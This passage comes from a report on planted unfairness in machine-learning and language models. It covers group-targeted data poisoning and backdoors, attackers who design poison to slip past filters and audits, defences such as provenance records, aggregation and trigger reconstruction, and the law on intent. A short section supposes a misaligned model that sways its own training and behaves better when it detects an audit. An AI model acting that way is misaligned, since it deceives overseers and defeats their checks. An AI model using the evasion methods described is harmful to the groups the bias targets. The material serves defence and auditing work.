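An attacker may control the training data, the model's weights, the training code or the finished model's inputs. Some attackers can add training examples but can't choose their labels, and some can only send questions and read the answers. With a generative system, an attacker may also control documents that the model looks up. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it, and a grey-box attacker knows some of it.

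The table applies these categories to six possible sources of planted unfairness.

| Attacker | What they can change | What they probably know | Possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contributor | Some training examples, often without the labels; web pages that a chatbot reads | Public datasets and the model's answers | Hostility to a group; discrediting the operator |
| Annotator | Labels or preference data for some examples | The labelling instructions and part of the data | Hostility; a bribe |
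| Supplier | A dataset, a pre-trained model or training software | Their own product, but little about its later use | Profit; serving a state |
| Insider | Data, weights, code or system prompt | Nearly everything, including the planned audits | A grudge; a bribe; politics |
| Developer | Everything, including what auditors see | Everything | Profit; political pressure |
| State | Whatever it can order, buy or steal from the others | Depends on whom it controls | Hostility to a minority; discrediting a rival's institutions |

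An attacker may not care about the target group. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that some people would attack a government agency's model to make it look unfair, and that others could profit by biasing credit or loan decisions. They note that an attacker could also reverse the attack to favour the disadvantaged group. A dishonest borrower could therefore bias a model towards whichever group they belong to, and the harm to everyone else would be a side effect.

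The motive affects how much secrecy the attacker needs. An attacker who wants lasting harm or a steady profit has to keep the gap hidden so that the operator keeps using the model, while one who wants a scandal needs the public to find it. A failed fairness audit serves the second attacker's aim, and if the agency then withdraws the model, the result is close to an availability breakdown. An agency that discovers a sudden, large gap should therefore check for tampering before it blames its own staff.

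The attack categories in NIST's guide to adversarial machine learning (Vassilev et al.) don't fit planted unfairness perfectly. The guide describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. An attacker using an artificial trigger does need both, but when the trigger is a dialect or an everyday phrase, users supply it themselves, and the attacker needs only the training data. The guide also excludes flaws that arise without an attacker, so an organisation that planned from it alone would have no plan for accidental bias.

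### Choosing what to test

Suppose a company's users belong to ten groups of equal size, and one group is hard to test because few of its members agree to take part. The company could skip that group and test the other nine thoroughly, with a 95% chance of catching a gap in any one of them. Or it could spend much of its budget on reaching the tenth group and have an 80% chance of catching a gap in any one of the ten.

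Let cᵢ be the chance that the audit catches a gap in group i, and pᵢ the chance that an accidental gap falls on that group. Then

chance of missing an accident = Σ pᵢ · (1 − cᵢ)

chance of missing an informed attack = the largest value of (1 − cᵢ)

To plan for accidental misalignment, developers can average the strength of their tests across the groups. An attacker who knows the plan will choose the group with the weakest test, so only the worst case matters. The results below use invented figures and assume that accidents are equally likely in all ten groups.

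| Plan | Chance of missing an accident | Chance of missing an informed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Test nine groups thoroughly | 14.5% | 100% |
| Test all ten less thoroughly | 20% | 20% |

A company worried only about accidents would test nine groups, while one worried about an informed attacker would test all ten. An attacker who didn't know the plan and picked a group at random would be no harder to catch than an accident. The informed attacker escapes detection 100% of the time only because they know which group the company skipped.

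Real accidents don't fall evenly across groups, however. A group that is hard to recruit for a test is often also rare in the training data, and models tend to make more mistakes on groups with few training examples. If half of all accidental gaps fell on the tenth group, testing only the other nine would miss 52.5% of them, and testing all ten would be the better plan against both problems.

### When the attacker has read the test

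Publishing a test helps prevent accidental bias. Developers can run it before release and fix what they find, and outsiders can repeat it to check the results. The drawback is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for a good score on it (Goodhart's law).

This can happen without an adversary. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true group gap of 5 points, and the test's random error is typically 2 points. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will typically be about 1.4 points. A developer who picks that version in good faith will think the problem is nearly solved. Retesting it on new people will usually reveal the mistake by giving a result much nearer 5 points.

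In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, someone who knows the measure deliberately builds a model that scores well on it but does harm the measure doesn't detect. Testing the model on new people doesn't solve this. A group-conditional backdoor that passes on one sample of ordinary inputs will also pass on the next, because neither sample contains the trigger.

A dishonest developer can also choose a fairness measure that makes its system look good. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) notes that researchers already study this practice, which they call "fairness hacking", and that the Act lets a system's provider choose the accuracy measure. In one version of the shortlisting example near the start, a provider could have reported a gap of zero by choosing demographic parity.

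Defences applied before training have the same problem. An anomaly detector that discards unusual training examples can remove many accidental errors, such as impossible ages or duplicated records, but an attacker who knows about it can design poison to pass it. Mehrabi and colleagues assumed that the defender would use such a detector, and both of their attack methods keep the poison within the range it accepts. The detector may still limit the damage, since it rules out the most extreme examples.

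Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the defences. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but explain that researchers study them to test a system against the worst case. An auditor can follow this principle and still keep the test cases confidential. If the method is public but the cases are new each time, an attacker who obtains one set gains little.

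### What a passed audit proves

How much a pass proves depends on how often the audit would have caught the problem. If p is the chance that a model is unfair before the audit, c is the chance that the audit catches the unfairness, and the audit never raises a false alarm, then

P(unfair | pass) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

If 100 of 1,000 models have accidental bias, an audit that catches such bias 90% of the time will fail 90 of the biased models and pass the other 10, along with the 900 fair models. A model that passes then has a 10 in 910 chance of being biased, or about 1.1%.

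Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 have planted unfairness, and the same audit catches it only 20% of the time. The audit will fail 20 of them and pass 80 along with the other 900, so the remaining risk is 80 / 980, or about 8.2%. Although the two risks were equal before the audit, planted unfairness is more than seven times as likely as accidental bias afterwards.

| | Accidental bias | Planted unfairness |
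|---|---|---|
| Risk before the audit | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the audit catches it | 90% | 20% |
| Risk after a pass | 1.1% | 8.2% |

False alarms would change little. If the audit wrongly failed 5% of fair models, the risks after a pass would be 1.2% and 8.6%.

All these percentages are illustrative, and 10% is probably much too high for planted unfairness, since nobody has publicly confirmed a case in a deployed model. If the starting risk were 1%, passing the audit would lower it to 0.8%. An operator could reasonably accept that risk, but nearly all of the reassurance would come from the rarity of attacks rather than the audit.

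Repeating the audit helps when chance caused the miss. If each run had an independent 90% chance of catching accidental bias, two runs would reduce the risk of such bias from 10% to about 0.1%. But if the audit leaves out the harmed group or the trigger, the second run will miss what the first one missed. If the 20% means that the audit can detect one attack in five, a second run leaves the risk of planted unfairness at 8.2%.

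The catch rate for attacks can also fall over time. If attackers learned to avoid the test completely, c would be zero, and a pass would leave the risk of planted unfairness at 10%. The audit could still catch 90% of accidental bias cases, so an operator who judged it by that record would not notice the change.

### Developers who want the bias, and models with no attacker

Most security advice is written for developers who want to keep attackers out. Access controls and records of where data came from do little to stop a developer who wants the bias, because that developer controls both. Users or regulators then have to provide the defense. Users can compare a model's answers for different groups, as researchers did with DeepSeek-R1, but they can't inspect its training data.

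A regulator may be able to inspect an AI company directly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the EU AI Act, lets officials from the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff. The Office may also order a company to explain its AI system, give access to it and retain data. A company that resists an inspection can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day it resists.

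These powers apply only to the systems the Office supervises, and only to premises inside the EU, so inspectors couldn't search a laboratory in China or California. Within those limits, inspectors can examine the internal records that could prove intent.

A model can also end up with a hidden bias that nobody intended, because repeated testing and retraining may remove only the biases that the test can detect. Suppose that 100 different biases could arise in a model and a developer's test can detect 90 of them. If the developer retrains the model until it passes, any bias that remains must be one of the other 10, which are the ones an informed attacker would have chosen.

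A misaligned model could go further and affect its own training, even without hostility to any group. In Hahm and colleagues' alignment-tampering experiments, raters rewarded a bias because it appeared in the model's better answers, although the researchers had deliberately linked the bias to answer quality. In NIST's terms, such a model controls some of the training data but not the labels, because it writes the answers and someone else ranks them.

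If a model also learned to recognise an audit and behave better during it, the auditor should plan for the worst case, as with an adversary, even though no person had attacked. Looking for a culprit would not help, and access controls would do little because the developer itself chooses to add the model's answers to the training data.

### Should one audit cover both?

One view is that auditors should measure outcomes and ignore causes, because a rejected applicant loses the same job whether an attacker or a careless annotator caused the rejection. A single thorough audit should then cover both planted and accidental unfairness. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that gives this view some technical support, showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the defender makes assumptions about the attack. If nobody can tell the two apart, auditors would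 have nothing distinctive to look for in a separate audit for planted unfairness.

The opposing view is that defending against an adaptive attacker calls for security methods, such as controlling who can change the data and testing defences against someone who knows how they work. An auditor can use past cases to estimate how often accidental bias is caught, because the next accident won't depend on what the auditor has published. No comparable record exists for attacks on deployed models, and if one did, the next attacker could study it and adapt.

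Supporters of a single audit can reply that security doesn't address the more common problem of ordinary bias. A company might guard its hiring records perfectly and still train a model on years of biased decisions. Spending on an unconfirmed threat also leaves less money for finding ordinary bias. And auditors can plan for the worst case when they check outcomes. The company with ten groups, for example, could test all of them.

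No audit can test every possible trigger, so some protection has to come before the audit. The cause of a failure also affects how to fix it. If a group was too rare in the training data, collecting more examples may close the gap. If somebody poisoned the data, retraining on it would bring the gap back, and the same person may have planted other behaviour that the audit missed.

An operator planning for an adversary shouldn't rely on one audit alone, but doesn't need a separate definition of unfairness. The operator can use the same measure of harm to decide whether to withdraw a model, whatever the cause. But passing an audit should be less reassuring if someone had both the access to plant a bias and the knowledge to keep the test from detecting it.

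### How the law treats intent

Discrimination law has a similar dispute. In the United States, disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, an account of new lending rules by the law firm Cooley, defines disparate impact by a policy's effects: it arises when a neutral policy falls disproportionately on a protected group, unless the policy meets a legitimate business need that a less harmful policy could not reasonably meet.

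*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), a Courthouse News report, describes how disparate impact claims have worked in employment. The worker first shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The worker then has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

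The difference between an attack and an accident matters when rejected job applicants sue for discrimination. If an outsider poisoned the employer's data, the applicants would probably struggle to prove disparate treatment, because the employer did not intend to discriminate. They might also never identify the attacker. A disparate-impact claim would not require them to prove intent or identify who was responsible. If they could show that the data was poisoned, they could propose an obvious alternative, the same model trained without the poison.

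US agencies have been abandoning disparate impact:

- A rule from the federal consumer finance regulator removed it from the regulation on credit discrimination with effect from 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).
- In June 2026, as Knappenberger reports, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional because they allowed liability "without regard to an employer's likely intent".
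- The Federal Trade Commission has stopped pursuing discrimination cases without specific discriminatory intent, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The Office of Legal Counsel would limit disparate impact to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On that reading, an employer who was the innocent victim of poisoning might not be liable. The Office's opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts. The Supreme Court is due to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the result could affect employment law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine and argues that traditional civil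 rights law is one of the few existing means of holding automated hiring to account.

The EU AI Act deals with bias and attacks in separate articles, both of which apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and medicine. *Article 10* (European Commission, official text as amended in July 2026) requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. This duty applies whether or not the bias was intentional, so it covers poisoned data as well as careless labelling.

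The European Commission's *Article 15* requires AI systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. A developer who plants a bias is not an unauthorised third party, and an employee with legitimate access may not be one either. Article 10 could still apply to the biased data in both cases, but it would rely on the company at fault to examine that data honestly.

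Nolte and colleagues find that the EU AI Act sets a slightly higher standard for accidents than for attacks. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attackers, perhaps because a provider has more control over its own mistakes. They call the distinction artificial, since the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both deliberate and accidental causes. The distinction could also cause confusion, because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof of compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

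The 2026 amendments also make subgroup audits legally easier. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not do. Providers of other AI systems, and organisations that use AI, may now do the same under the same safeguards. One condition is that they delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An investigator who suspected an attack a year later might have to collect the data again.

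Articles 10 and 15 do not apply yet. Under the amendments, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If someone poisoned a private company's hiring model in 2026, the model could therefore stay exempt from both articles as long as its design didn't change significantly.

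## Which defences protect the training data and the training process?

A developer who wants protection that doesn't depend on an audit has to start with the training data.

### Knowing who supplied what

For each training example, a developer can record who supplied it, who labelled it and any later changes. If an audit finds a gap between groups, the developer can use this record to check whether the suspicious labels came from a few sources and, if so, delete everything those sources supplied and retrain. The record doesn't reveal poisoned data by itself. For a public dataset, the developer can compare the file's checksum, a short code that changes if anything in the file does, with the original publisher's. This check can detect a copy that someone altered after publication, but not poisoned data that the publisher included.

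The record should also cover how the supplier chose the examples, because a supplier can do harm just by choosing which genuine examples to include, as Van and colleagues did.

Limiting how much each contributor can add makes an attack more work. Poisoning 1% of the comment filter's training data took about 1,800 comments, so if each contributor could add only 20, the attacker would need 90 accounts. The same limit would hardly slow an attack on a narrow group, because the 29 images that raised one cluster's error rate by 50 points in the face classifier would take only two accounts. Limiting each contributor's share of a group's examples is therefore better than limiting their share of the whole dataset, although the developer then has to know who belongs to which group. Limits also work better on hospitals or paid annotators than on anonymous web users, who can open more accounts.

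A developer can protect labels by having three annotators judge each example and keeping the majority answer. If 5% of annotators are dishonest and the developer assigns work at random, only 0.7% of examples will have two or more dishonest annotators. Small groups get less protection. If only four annotators read a language and two of them conspire, the pair will outvote an honest colleague on half the examples in that language. Majority voting also doesn't prevent accidental bias when honest annotators share a prejudice.

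### Filters that discard unusual examples

Poisoned examples are often unusual, so many defences score how unusual each example is and discard the highest-scoring ones before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) examines five such filters. One discards examples far from the average of their class, and another discards those that a model trained on all the data fits badly. The paper reports that stronger attacks get past these filters. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes an attack that slightly alters images, and reports that when a filter removed 500 images, an average of 248 were poisoned. Removing 500 images at random would have caught about 200.

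Jagielski and colleagues tested several filters against their own attacks on narrow groups. The table shows two of them, which look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal representations of its training examples. Damage is the rise in the target group's error rate, in percentage points.

| Filter and data | Poison found | Training data removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
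| Activation clustering, faces | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Spectral signatures, faces | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Activation clustering, film reviews | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Spectral signatures, film reviews | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Activation clustering caught every poisoned face, but it also removed a quarter of the training data, and the group was hardly better off. In the last row, random removal would have caught about 15% of the poison, and the filter did slightly worse.

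A third filter, TRIM, repeatedly retrains the model on the examples it fits best. Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned examples, which no real defender would know. On the face data, it cut the damage to the worst-hit cluster from 48 points to zero, but the damage to another cluster rose from 24 points to 26. This can happen when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones within a group. The model then learns the false labels and fits the clean examples poorly, so the filter removes them.

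### When the filter removes the wrong people

Members of small groups can look unusual too. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured the harm this causes with EPIc, a filter that discards examples that affect training differently from the others. One of their tasks was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. They poisoned 1% of the data with an ordinary backdoor and ran the filter in three ways.

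| What the filter did | Accuracy for the worst-served group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spared the small group | 54.8% | 93.9% |
| Worked as designed | 40.5% | 94.0% |
| Removed the small group as early as possible | 34.8% | 93.7% |

The filter stopped the backdoor in all three cases. As designed, it also discarded the rarest group's examples at about the same rate as the poison, which lowered the worst-served group's accuracy by 14 points on the celebrity dataset. Overall accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the harm. On a second dataset, of birds, the loss was between 3 and 7 points. Each result averages only three runs, and the bird differences are within the variation between runs, so the celebrity result is more reliable.

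The same confusion also benefits the attacker when a developer tries to help small groups. Developers who don't know which group each example belongs to sometimes train a first model, assume that many of the examples it gets wrong come from neglected groups, and repeat those examples in the training data for a second model. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that one such method picked out 97% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poison. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when they kept the poison from being repeated. Combining such a method with a filter didn't solve the problem, because settings strict enough to stop the attack removed too many of the small group, and settings that spared the group let the poison through.

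They also proved that, under certain assumptions, mislabelled copies of the easiest group's examples are harder for a model to learn than any honest group's examples. This is a problem for methods that repeat difficult examples. It is less of a problem for filters, because if the poison were always the hardest to learn, a filter that stopped at the right point would remove it before reaching the small group. In the experiments, though, EPIc removed the poison and the small group's examples at similar rates.

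Privacy filters show a similar pattern. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests one on coloured images of digits, where some combinations of colour and digit are rare. The filter removed images with rare combinations more often and lowered accuracy on them. The proposed explanation is that models memorise rare examples more, so any method that limits memorisation has to act on them.

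Looking for harmful content instead of unusual examples isn't reliable either, because harmful training data can pass a safety screen.

### Many models and a vote

Some defences come with a proof that a limited amount of poison cannot change a particular answer. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote among the models. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based on the example's contents, so adding or deleting one example affects only one part and therefore at most one vote.

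Suppose 100 models judge a job applicant, and 60 vote to shortlist and 40 to reject. Each vote that changes sides narrows the lead by two. Nine poisoned examples could at worst make it 51 to 49, and the answer stands. Ten could produce a tie. If the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the number of added or deleted examples that certainly can't change the result is

(v₁ − v₂ − 1) / 2, rounded down.

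Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one addition, so it can affect two votes.

The guarantee holds however clever the attacker is. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. On a simple dataset of handwritten digits, the method protected at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or deleted images. In a different test, the number was 20 added or deleted images, or 176 flipped labels if the attacker could only flip labels.

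The drawback is that each model trains on little data. To withstand 1,800 poisoned comments, or 1% of the comment filter's training set, a developer would need at least 3,601 models that all agree, each trained on about 50 comments. A better design may not help much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method, but *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both versions are within a constant factor of the best possible. That argument depends on an unproved conjecture and on using models that learn from as little data as possible.

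The guarantee is probably weaker for small groups. If a group has 200 training examples and the developer trains 100 models, each model gets two on average and about 13 get none. Models trained on so few examples of a group are likely to disagree about its members. With a vote of 55 to 45, the guarantee covers only four poisoned examples. Every answer comes with a vote count, so a developer can check this and publish the typical margin for each group. A wide margin shows only that a small amount of poison couldn't have changed the answer, not that the answer is right. If all 100 models learned the same accidental bias, their biased answers would be unanimous and so have the strongest guarantee.

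### Fairness rules can help the attacker

A developer can require a model to treat groups alike on the training data, but Van and colleagues showed that poisoned data can defeat such a rule. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, had already found that the rule can make a model easier to attack. They trained simple models on the COMPAS reoffending data, with race as the group and a cap on the equalised odds gap. Their attack was designed to lower accuracy, but it also made the models less fair.

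The table shows the equalised odds gap on test data, in percentage points, when the attacker added one record for every ten honest ones. The attacker chose which records to add but didn't change their labels.

| Largest gap allowed in training | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attack that exploits the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21 | 26 | not given |
| 10 points | 11 | 19 | 29 |
| 1 point | 6 | 30 | 37 |
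| None at all | 7 | 27 | 53 |

The models with the strictest fairness rule were among the fairest without an attack, but became the least fair when the attacker exploited the rule. Most of the records used to exploit it were of Black defendants with the rarer outcome, the smallest combination of group and outcome in the data. A model without a fairness rule mostly didn't fit these records, because a few odd cases add little to its total error. A model with a rule has to fit them, because they make up much of a group whose error rates must match the other group's. Fitting them makes the model less accurate for everyone else, and accuracy fell more for white defendants, the majority, than for Black defendants.

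The ordinary attack gives a fairer comparison, because Chang and colleagues used it on every model. Under this attack, the models with a rule ended at 19 to 30 points and the model without one at 26, so the rule mostly stopped helping. The evidence on accuracy is clearer. When the attacker added one record for every five honest ones, models with a rule did little better than always giving the most common answer, while models without one stayed noticeably more accurate. Chang and colleagues had moved the hardest cases out of the honest data and into the pool the attacker could draw on, which may have made the attacks more effective than they would be on ordinary data.

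### How the damage grows as a group shrinks

Two groups of theorists have asked whether a better learning method could avoid this. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, assume an attacker who knows everything about the data and the method and can rewrite a randomly chosen share α of the examples. They proved that for any learning method there are situations in which the attacker has at least an even chance of adding

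α / 2P₀

or more to the demographic parity gap, up to a maximum of 100 points, where P₀ is the smaller group's share of the population. The model's accuracy stays as high as it could possibly be, and collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker still controls the same share.

The proof describes two populations that differ only in a few rare kinds of people, and a developer who must choose between two models, each fairer on one population than on the other. The attacker rewrites examples until the data from both populations look the same. The developer can't tell which population is real, so any method picks the wrong model for at least one of them. The proof rules out a method that is safe in every case, but because it uses a constructed worst case, it doesn't show that ordinary datasets are this vulnerable.

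Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, are more optimistic. They let the developer add randomness, so that for some people the model ignores its own decision and flips a weighted coin. To see why this helps, consider a model that really is fair. By corrupting a share α of the data, an attacker can change a group's apparent shortlisting rate under that model by at most

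α / ((1 − α)r + α),

where r is the group's share of the population. A fair model can therefore look unfair, and a rule that checks the corrupted data would reject it. A few coin flips can bring the apparent rates back into line without changing many decisions.

The table applies both formulas to an attacker who controls 1% of the data.

| Group's share | Extra parity gap the attacker can force, worst case | Largest change in the group's apparent rate |
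|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 9 points |
| 2% | 25 points | 34 points |

Blum and colleagues proved that if a model can make some decisions at random, the accuracy lost under demographic parity is at most a multiple of α, the share of training data that is poisoned. That is the best possible even without a fairness rule. For equal opportunity, the loss grows with the square root of α, so poisoning 1% of the data could reduce accuracy by nearer 10 percentage points than 1, ignoring constant factors. For equalised odds, the loss can be large even when α is tiny. If a group is small enough, an attacker can add a copy of each member with the opposite label. No model can then do better than guessing for that group on the corrupted data, and the rule requires it to do equally badly for everybody else. Chang and colleagues had seen much the same effect in experiments.

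These results concern accuracy, and Blum and colleagues check fairness only on the corrupted data. They acknowledge that overall accuracy can remain optimal while the information about the smaller group is "almost entirely washed out", so the results offer little reassurance to a developer who cares about that group. Konstantinov and Lampert conclude that strict data collection matters because it reduces α.

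### An attack that no algorithm can undo

Jagielski and colleagues proved that some attacks on narrow groups have no purely algorithmic defence, using the same trick of copying people with the opposite label. In their proof, n training examples are divided among k groups, and the model gives everyone in a group the same answer, based only on that group's labels. The smallest group has at most n/k examples, and the attacker adds a copy of each one with the label reversed. The group then has equal numbers of each label, and nothing in the data shows which examples are honest, so no method can recover the original answer more than half the time. Attacking a very small group takes very few poisoned examples. For instance, if a group makes up 1% of the population and the dataset has 1,000 examples, 20 poisoned examples are enough with a probability above 99%.

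Defenders can try to make each of the proof's assumptions fail. Real models don't always decide group by group, and honest examples of similar people outside the group can keep an attack from changing the model's decisions about the group, as Rose and colleagues found. Records of where the data came from can also help a developer choose between two sets of labels that otherwise look equally plausible. If 50 people supplied one set and two new accounts supplied the other, the developer has good reason to prefer the first.

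The most direct remedy is a set of trusted examples for each group, with labels the developer has checked. Very few are needed in the idealised case. If the honest answer is right for 90% of a group's members, most of the labels in a set of five trusted examples will differ from that answer less than 1% of the time. But real attacks usually shift only part of a group's results, and detecting that can take hundreds of cases, as the calculations for subgroup audits showed. The developer must also have trusted examples for whichever group the attacker picks, which may be an unnamed cluster.

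Trusted examples could also make filters fairer. Some newer filters use 10 to 1,000 of them to learn what unpoisoned data look like. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these filters to keep discarding small groups if the sample contains few of their members. They suggest using a sample that is balanced by group and free of poison, but say both may be hard to achieve.

### Protecting preference data

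In Nika and colleagues' proofs, the attacker can write pairs of answers that differ in any way they choose. A developer can prevent this by having its own model write the answers and letting raters only choose between them. A dishonest rater can then plant a bias against a group only if the dataset contains pairs that differ in how they treat that group.

This defence fails if the model came from the attacker, as in the alignment-tampering experiments by Hahm and colleagues, where raters rewarded a bias because it appeared in the better answers. They tried three reward models as defences. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer can affect its score, in order to remove irrelevant features. WARM averages the weights of several reward models trained with different settings. RRM adds comparisons meant to separate what answers the request from what doesn't. None of them solved the problem,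 and they made little difference when the system picked the best of several answers. Because the bias did go with better answers in these data, a reward model that learned to discount it would also discount much of what raters liked.

Collecting fresh comparisons did eventually slow the bias, because by the later rounds nearly every answer contained it. Both answers in a pair were usually biased, so the rater's choice no longer gave any information about the bias. A developer could try to slow the bias from the start by adding pairs of equally good answers, one with a suspected bias and one without. In the earlier interview example, suppose raters preferred the answer without the remark about women 79% of the time. The weight on the remark would settle at about −1.3, however many of the original pairs had rewarded it. A real reward model would need many such pairs, and the developer would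 have to guess which bias to test for.

Limiting how much data comes from any one model might also help. Hahm and colleagues mixed biased comparisons into ordinary ones and found that the bias began to grow when the biased comparisons made up 5% of the data, but not at 3%. This was one experiment with a single keyword, so it doesn't show that 3% is safe in general.

Hahm and colleagues also proposed a warning sign that developers could look for during training. A model prepared for this attack gives two distinct kinds of answer to the same request, and the biased kind scores higher. They drew 512 answers to each of 200 requests and tested whether the answers fell into two such clusters. The test flagged 50 requests for the prepared model and two for an ordinary one, and the most common two-word phrase in the flagged requests was the trigger. But when used to identify requests containing the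 trigger, the test had a false positive rate of 56%, and they don't consider it a practical detector yet.

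## How can a finished model be tested and repaired?

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't check the data used to train it. It can still test how the model behaves, inspect the weights if it has them, and try to remove any problems it finds.

### Changing only the group

In paired testing, an auditor gives a model two inputs that differ only in a cue about a person's group. If the answers consistently differ, the cue must be the reason.

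Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to sort job applications. An auditor asks it, "Amina Yusuf has run a warehouse team of 12 for six years. Should we invite her to interview for site supervisor?" The auditor then sends the same request with the name Emma Young. One pair proves little, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor repeats the test with 200 invented applications.

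| | Emma invited | Emma rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Amina invited | 90 | 6 |
| Amina rejected | 20 | 84 |

The chatbot invites Emma 55% of the time and Amina 48%, a gap of 7 points. It treats the two alike in 174 pairs, invites only Emma in 20, and invites only Amina in 6. A chatbot that ignored the names would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time. If the auditor had used two separate sets of 200 applicants instead of pairs, chance would produce a gap of 7 points or more about 16% of the time.

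The auditor doesn't need to know who is qualified, and can write as many applications from a small group as the test requires. But a name can suggest class or age as well as religion, so the auditor should use several names for each group. It is sometimes right for the answer to differ between groups, since a patient's age can properly affect a diagnosis. And nobody can change the patient's sex in a chest X-ray without changing the rest of the image.

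Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, used paired tests to measure how eleven language models ranked emergency calls on a five-level scale. Religious appearance made the most difference, followed by gender and race. In several scenarios, the demographic cue moved the ranking in the direction opposite to what a stereotype would predict. Police forces could run the same kind of test on local scenarios before choosing a model. Nothing suggests anyone planted these biases, so a gap in a paired test is evidence of unfairness but not of an attack.

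Paired testing can expose planted unfairness when the group cue is also the trigger, as with a dialect. If the trigger is something else, neither version contains it and a group-conditional backdoor passes. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can add it to both versions:

effect of the trigger = gap with the trigger − gap without it

Trying every possible trigger this way isn't feasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 200 pairs of applications, testing single words would take 20 million requests, and testing two-word combinations would take about 500 billion.

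### Searching for the worst-treated group

Paired tests cover only the groups that the auditor thinks of. A search program can look for others. It takes test cases with known correct answers, marks the model's mistakes, and looks for a description that fits many of the mistakes and few of the correct decisions. One method is to build a decision tree, which splits people by whichever attribute best separates mistakes from correct decisions, then splits each resulting group again. The program might find that the model is wrong for 31% of women over 60 in one district, compared with 10% of people overall.

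Splitting by one attribute at a time can fail on the gerrymandering example from Kearns and colleagues, because neither race nor sex alone affects the approval rate there. A program that split by two attributes together would find the pattern.

The search also exaggerates what it finds, because it picks the worst result out of many. Among 1,000 separate groups of 50 people, all with a true error rate of 10%, the worst will typically have a measured error rate of about 26%. The auditor should therefore set aside some test cases and measure the suspected group again on those.

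Some harmed groups have no name, like the clusters that Jagielski and colleagues attacked. A program with access to the model's internal representations can look for such groups by clustering cases that the model represents similarly and comparing error rates across clusters. For language models, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automatic search that needs no list of groups. It clusters the inputs for a task, proposes concepts that might affect the answers, and tests each concept with paired inputs. It also checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the concept, because someone reading the reasoning would miss a bias that it leaves out.

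A search can find an everyday trigger if the test data contain it and the program can use it as an attribute. For example, if the records include who wears glasses, the search could identify "people over 60 with glasses" as a badly treated group. It won't find an artificial trigger unless somebody has already used it on the test cases.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction starts from the model instead of a list of suspects. For each answer y* that the model can give, a detector looks for a short string of words, τ, that pushes as many inputs as possible towards that answer:

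find the τ that minimises Σ ℓ(x with τ → y*)

The sum covers a small sample of clean inputs. The detector uses the model's weights to find the change to the string that would lower the sum most, makes that change and repeats. A model without a backdoor should have no short string that changes nearly every answer, so finding one is a strong sign of a backdoor.

Xue and colleagues tested two such detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, giving them 20 clean examples of each class. They built 50 backdoored models and 50 clean ones for each of three attacks on the comment filter.

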